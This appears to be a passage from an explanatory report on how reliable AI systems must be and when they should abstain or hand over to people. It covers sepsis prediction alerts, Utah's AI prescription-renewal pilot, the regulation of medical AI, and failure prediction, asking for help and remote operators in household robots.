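By the rule of three, software would have to clear about 2,150 images without an important miss to show that its rate of such misses was below one in 700. The comparison with radiologists is rough, since their rate covers all their X-rays and the software would clear only the easiest. The software should therefore do better than one in 700 before anyone calls it as safe as a radiologist.

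### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the risk is high.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic's own tests had found 0.76 to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which trains on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The second version ranked patients by risk much better, but it still gave staff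 a great many alarms to deal with, and only a small share of them were correct.

When a condition is uncommon, a model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms, as with the bank's fraud alarms. The model also updates a patient's risk throughout the stay, and each new score is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 100 scores had an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, 63 percent of stays without the condition would include at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower, because scores for the same patient tend to move together. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate such models per patient, for example by using the patient's highest score. That method counts ten false alarms for one patient as a single error, even though a nurse has to answer each of them.

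The system can still be useful even if few of its alarms are correct. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4 percent rise in mortality. By Chow's rule, many unnecessary checks are worthwhile if missing a case does far more harm than an unnecessary check, unless staff get so many alarms that they start to ignore them. The validation study recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and silence some alerts. Silencing repeat alarms for a few hours would reduce the number staff have to handle, but it could also hide the fact that a patient was getting worse.

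AUROC doesn't show whether a model detects illness before the staff do. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis, a high risk score improves the model's AUROC without helping the patient. A hospital needs to count the cases in which an alarm came before the staff acted and changed the treatment.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the safeguards: the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, it automatically passes certain cases to a doctor, and physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system can renew only drugs that a licensed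 professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days.

When the pilot began, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the figure comes from the company's own study of urgent-care consultations by video or phone. In the same study, the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's in only four cases out of five. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, so both figures may be right, but neither measures how safely the system renews prescriptions.

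The state has since published results from the first five months. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* gives the main percentages, from which we can calculate the outcomes per 100 requests.

| Per 100 requests (rounded) | Physician would renew | Physician wanted a review or more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 9 | 19 |

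Coverage was therefore 72 percent. Physicians disagreed with 9 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, which would be its selective risk if every disagreement were an error. The AI recommended renewing about a quarter of the 25 or so requests that physicians thought needed more attention. If nobody had reviewed its output, those patients would have got their drugs without, for example, the lab results the physician wanted to see.

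Missing a lab result is usually much less serious than prescribing a dangerous drug, and the published summary doesn't report how many of the disagreements could have caused harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was also small and that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has started an independent review. When the article was published, a doctor was still checking the AI's work.

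The planned 250 patients would be too few to prove a very low error rate. Even if the AI made no mistakes, its true error rate could be as high as 1.2 percent. The pilot includes 192 drugs, so many would have two patients or fewer.

The physician reviewers judged each request from the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice if it failed to ask about a new medicine. Utah considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and weighed the benefits against the information US clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). That is a sensible comparison, because many clinicians don't have complete records either. But it still needs a measured error rate for ordinary renewals, which agreement with Doctronic's physicians doesn't provide.

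### Do clinicians catch the AI's errors?

Clinicians seem good at dismissing false alarms. In the chest X-ray study, the AI found 5,289 apparent discrepancies between images and reports. An outside radiologist judged only 47 of them to be important missed findings, and the hospitals' radiologists then rejected 12 of those. In MASAI, the AI gave the top risk score to images from around a tenth of the women, though fewer than one in 100 of all the women screened had cancer. Radiologists still recalled no more healthy women than without AI.

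False reassurance is harder to catch, because nothing prompts the clinician to look again. A radiologist reading a mammogram alone may search it less carefully if the AI gave it a low risk score. MASAI found no large rise in interval cancers, so any harm from this can't have outweighed the method's benefits by much. But the total number of interval cancers doesn't show how many cancers radiologists missed because they trusted a low score.

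The Utah physicians did question 9 percent of the proposed renewals, which suggests they weren't approving everything automatically. But they knew the state would publish their verdicts, and they were reviewing a new system. A doctor who has approved 2,000 renewals in a row might be less attentive. The state could check for this by adding requests with known problems.

### What the rules require

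In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of each device's accuracy. The EU's AI Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state its level of accuracy and how the maker measured it, but the Act's requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

US requirements depend on the type of device. For software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, federal regulations require the labelling to report diagnostic accuracy and its statistical uncertainty, for example as a confidence interval. These figures describe the software's average performance in a test. None of these provisions requires a device to give a calibrated probability for each patient or to abstain when its confidence is low.

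Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people will use such tools for triage anyway, and suggest that regulators may need to test them before release, as they do with medical devices. Utah instead loosened regulation to make its pilot possible. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

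An accuracy figure from before a product's launch can also go out of date. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes a program at the University of Pennsylvania that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die soon, so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them. The program's predictions became 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic, and it failed hundreds of times to prompt that conversation. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he didn't believe any US health system could properly validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Even at Stanford, a leading hospital, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of staff time.

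## Confidence and abstention in the home

Published views on how reliable a household robot has to be allow failure rates that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Corso (2026), in *Beyond the CES hype*, argues that home robots must work safely 99.999 percent of the time, because one mistake could mean a burner left on, a missed pill or a fall in the shower. According to Asplund, in *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, Kyle Vogt, who runs the home-robot start-up The Bot Company, thinks one nine (90 percent) is enough, because a failure only leaves a toy on the floor.

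In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) take a view closer to Vogt's. They think a general-purpose robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90 percent reliability would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. In their view, the range of tasks matters more than reliability on each one, because homes keep changing and owners would not want to retrain a robot after buying new pans.

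### One nine or five

Two of the three parties have a commercial interest. Corso is a professor who co-founded Voxel51, an AI company, and his article calls for more and better-protected training data. Vogt needs buyers and investors to believe that a useful robot is close. Investors valued his company at $2 billion before it had released a product, according to Reuters' *Former Cruise CEO Vogt's robotics startup valued at $2 billion*. Epoch AI does not sell robots, and a donation funded its report.

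Vogt's own claim is narrower than the paraphrase, because he accepts low reliability for picking up toys and doesn't claim that it would be enough for a stove. In Cheeky Pint's *The Bot Company founder and CEO Kyle Vogt on home robots*, he described a prototype that spent 30 minutes picking up toys and missed one of 49. He called this "like 95%, one 9 of reliability", although 48 out of 49 is 98 percent, and said that everyone watching wanted to buy the robot. (His interviewer, John Collison, is one of the company's investors, according to Sacra's *The Bot Company*.) But he said the company won't start with laundry or dishes, because people are particular about them and mistakes are expensive.

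Vogt has a good reason to choose such tasks, because he estimates that each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times as much engineering work as the one before. Under Karpathy's rule, every nine takes the same amount. If Vogt is right, the fifth nine would take about 10,000 times as much work as the first.

Corso's figure is hard to apply because he doesn't say what he is counting. Taken literally, 99.999 percent of the time allows about five minutes of failure a year. If it refers to tasks, a robot that does 50 a day could fail about once every five and a half years.

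Most of the disagreement disappears if each task has its own reliability standard. The frequencies and tolerable failure rates in this table are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Task | Times a day | Likely failure | Can someone undo it? | Tolerable in one home | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a toy | 50 | It stays on the floor | Yes, in seconds | One a day | 98% |
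| Folding a garment | 10 | A bad fold | Yes, in a minute | One a day | 90% |
| Loading a glass | 10 | Broken glass | No, but a new one is cheap | One in three months | 99.9% |
| Handing over a pill | 2 | A missed or double dose | Sometimes | One in 100 years | 99.999% |
| Turning off a burner | 2 | It stays on and may start a fire | Only if someone notices | One in 1,000 years | 99.9999% |

Vogt's standard suits the first two rows and Corso's suits the last two. Even 99.999 percent may be too low for a burner once many people own the robot. At two burners a day, one home would have a failure about every 137 years, but a million homes would have 20 a day. Most of those failures wouldn't cause a fire, and people leave burners on too. Corso gives no figure for how often people do this, which a buyer would need to compare them fairly with the robot. A stove that switches itself off might be a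 cheaper remedy than a robot that fails 100 times less often.

The severity of a failure also depends on where it happens. A toy left in the middle of a playroom is a nuisance, but someone could trip over one left on the stairs and break a leg. The robot's maker could set a stricter standard for the stairs, or have the robot check them twice.

### What household robots can do now

Rivière and Denain rate tasks on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. None of their six household tasks had reached the pilot stage by February 2026.

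| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots do parts of the job, but none does all of it |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot has taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
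| Watering plants | Significant limits | Spills water and pours it on leaves |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |

The laundry figures come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Robots do better when every item is alike. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4 percent and no human help. That is better than two nines (99 percent), but household laundry is more varied and includes items such as jeans and inside-out jumpers.

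Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports two results from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The best method succeeded 89.4 percent of the time on RLBench, a set of short, controlled tasks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which is built around 1,000 realistic household activities, the best team fully completed 12.4 percent of tasks. Both benchmarks run in simulation, so neither measures a robot in a real home, although Ticong presents the gap as the difference between the laboratory and the living room.

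The score is low partly because the chores are long. A robot that got each step right 90 percent of the time would finish a 20-step chore only 12 percent of the time. On a third benchmark, ResponsibleRobotBench, which adds hazards such as fire and electricity, the best model completed 64 percent of tasks safely.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of household challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter within months. But such a challenge only requires a robot to complete a task once. According to Rivière and Denain, the company's average success rate on the challenge tasks was about 52 percent.

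### Asking before acting

A robot that fails one task in ten would be more useful if it could predict which one and ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask.

Suppose there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. KnowNo works like this:

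1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The software labels the options A to E and asks the model which is correct. The probability of each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

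The example is from the paper, but the scores here are invented.

| Option | Score for "the bowl" | Score for "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 52% | 90% |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 31% | 3% |
| Put the plastic bowl beside the microwave | 8% | 4% |
| Put the metal bowl beside the microwave | 4% | 1% |
| An option not listed here | 5% | 2% |

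With a threshold of 15 percent, two options remain after the vague instruction, so the robot asks which bowl the person means, but only one remains after the precise instruction, so the robot acts without asking.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold using 400 example scenarios in which a person had marked the right option. For a target of 85 percent, they made it slightly more cautious than the basic conformal method would, so that they could be 99 percent confident of meeting the target with the particular examples they had collected.

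This guarantee doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures can be. If the model gave the metal bowl 80 percent and the plastic one 10, only the metal bowl would pass, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking. An 85 percent target allows up to 15 failures in 100 scenarios, and a fire counts the same as a can in the wrong drawer. A maker could add a separate rule that the robot always asks before heating anything.

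Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Without help, the robot chose a correct plan 62 percent of the time and completed 51 percent of the tasks. With KnowNo, it asked for help in 67 percent of trials, chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time and completed 76 percent of the tasks. The completion rate was still lower than the rate of correct plans because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

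The researchers also tried replacing the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters regardless of the options. The plans were still right 87 percent of the time, but the system asked for help in 86 percent of cases. So a model with poor confidence scores can still meet the target if it asks for help more often.

For a job with several steps, KnowNo sets the threshold from the lowest score that the right option receives at any step. In a test where a robot arm sorted three food items by a person's tastes, this raised the share of correct plans from 41 to 76 percent. The robot asked at least one question in 92 percent of trials.

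Few people would keep a robot that asked for help with two thirds of its tasks. Vogt says in the same interview that a home robot has to free people from work rather than ask for help every five minutes. A robot would probably ask less often in practice, because many of the test instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Rivière and Denain argue that a slow robot is acceptable because it can work while its owner is out. But even occasional questions weaken that argument, because the robot has to wait if the owner doesn't answer.

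The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly and that new scenarios resemble the 400 examples. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the examples in the user's home. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. A household that moved or had a baby might have to repeat the work.

Asking the user a question doesn't help when the robot understands the task but can't do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses this with a system that predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes those outcomes in words, and has a vision-language model choose the one that fits the instruction. The system uses conformal prediction to decide whether to act, ask the user or request more training. If the robot can't open the microwave door, for example, more training might help, but asking which bowl to use would not.

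### Confidence during a movement

KnowNo checks a plan written in words, but many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Some of these models output each movement as a series of tokens. OpenVLA, for example, uses seven to specify the arm's position, its rotation and the gripper. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether the average probability of the chosen tokens matched the robot's chance of finishing the task.

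The experiments used four models in a simulator, with 500 trials for each set of ten tasks. In the detailed tests of OpenVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, when confidence also differed most between successful and failed attempts. Calibration then levelled off or got worse, probably because the tokens give the model's confidence in its next movement, not in the whole task. A robot that has already knocked over a bottle may have high confidence in its next arm movement even though it can no longer succeed.

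Zollo and Zemel had another model write 20 rewordings of each instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and averaged the confidence across them. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40 percent for OpenVLA, but slightly raised one version of ECE for MolmoAct.

A separate failure detector can work without relying on the model's confidence in its next movement. *SAFE* (2025) uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the attempt is failing. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the task, based on how the failure score normally varies in successful attempts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does, which should catch more failures but also cause more false alarms.

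An alarm is of little use after the glass has hit the floor, so *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. Its detector, VLA-TuG, was trained only on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake. The table shows VLA-TuG's early-detection score, which averages the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. Random alarms would score about 20.

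| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Simulation, unfamiliar skills | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6 | 44.5 |
| Real robot, unfamiliar tasks | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The test conditions in the last row are the closest to a new home, and both detectors were only slightly better than chance there. The real-robot test covered just eight tasks. The scores also depend on a language model, which labeled the start of each failure from the videos.

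VLA-TuG also limits missed failures and false alarms together, while earlier methods limited only false alarms. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target, no threshold could meet both limits, so the method returned none. In all the other runs, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of those runs, compared with at most 21 percent for the older methods.

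A failure detector that works well on today's robots could become a nuisance on better ones because, as with the bank's fraud alarms, a smaller share of its alarms are right when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of failures in time and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of successful attempts. If the robot fails half its tasks, 80 percent of the alarms are right, but if it fails one in 100, only 4 percent are.

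A general language model can also supervise the robot. According to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, newer models are better at recognizing when a proposed movement will fail. Even the best supervisors slightly reduce performance on tasks the robot's own model can already do, but they help with tasks it can't do alone.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A chatbot changes nothing by declining to answer, but a robot that stops halfway through a job may leave a burner on or block the stairs while holding a full laundry basket. Rivière and Denain note that timing makes errors in cooking impossible to recover from, and a pause can be such an error.

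Chow's rule covers this if the penalty for handing over includes the harm done by stopping. Suppose spilling a pan of hot oil has a penalty of 100. Before the robot lifts the pan, waiting for help has a penalty of 1, so the robot should go ahead only if it is more than 99 percent likely to succeed. Once the pan is in the air, freezing might have a penalty of 30, and the robot should carry on if its chance of success is above 70 percent. A robot that is 90 percent confident should therefore wait for help before lifting the pan, but carry on if it has already lifted it.

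The best time to hand over is therefore just before a step that the robot can't safely interrupt. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with a simulated robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if its confidence was in the lowest 10 percent for that stage of the task and the gripper was touching or within a few inches of an object. In one trial, confidence fell sharply before the robot reached the bottle and knocked it over, so the rule could have prevented the accident. In another, confidence began low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would also have stopped a third attempt that succeeded. These examples are hand-picked, and no one has measured how often such a rule would help.

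Some checks come even earlier, before the robot moves. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests scores for deciding whether to refer a task, based on how far two separately trained models disagree. Checking at this stage avoids dangerous interruptions, but it can't catch a problem that develops later, such as a child walking into the kitchen. A robot also needs to anticipate what people nearby will do. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found that models that are better at ranking a person's likely next actions don't necessarily have more reliable confidence.

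If a robot has to stop midway, it needs a safe way to do so, such as putting the pan down and turning off the heat. The right response depends on the type of failure, which VLA-TuG also predicts. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using this prediction to choose between stopping, trying again and calling a person. In one demonstration, the detector sounded an alarm before a gripper missed a toy mushroom, another model corrected the arm's path, and the robot picked the mushroom up. The researchers didn't measure how often such corrections work.

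### Remote operators and privacy

Companies already have remote workers take over when a robot can't handle a task. 1X, which sells the humanoid NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, provides human operators for complex tasks, according to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. The Bot Company also resolves unusual failures remotely, according to Sacra's *Fleet Learning Reduces Support Costs*. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but many unusual situations needed an operator.

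Remote help lets a company sell a robot before it is reliable, and each rescue provides training data. But the less reliable the robot is, the more operators the company needs. Suppose a robot is given 50 tasks a day and hands over one in ten, and each hand-over takes an operator five minutes. Each home then needs 25 minutes of help a day, so an operator working eight hours could serve about 19 homes. If the robot handed over one task in 100, the same operator could serve about 190. Raising the share of tasks the robot handles alone from 90 to 99 percent could decide whether the business makes money, even if no customer notices fewer mistakes.

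A longer hand-over also means a greater loss of privacy, because a stranger is looking into the home the whole time. Corso credits Waymo's remote team with helping its cars through confusing situations, but writes that in the home "another human is not the answer". He also worries that the recordings a robot would send to the cloud could reveal when a family eats and how it argues.

1X blurs people in the operator's view and lets owners mark areas as off limits. Both protections have drawbacks. An operator moving a hot pan needs to see exactly where a child's hands are, and blurring could hide them. An operator also needs a working connection and a few seconds to understand the scene, so they would be too slow to catch a falling glass.

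The conflict between privacy and safety is strongest in Corso's examples. People would probably least want a stranger watching them shower, and a fall there could do the most harm. If a household bars remote operators from the bathroom, the robot shouldn't do any job there that it might need their help to finish safely.
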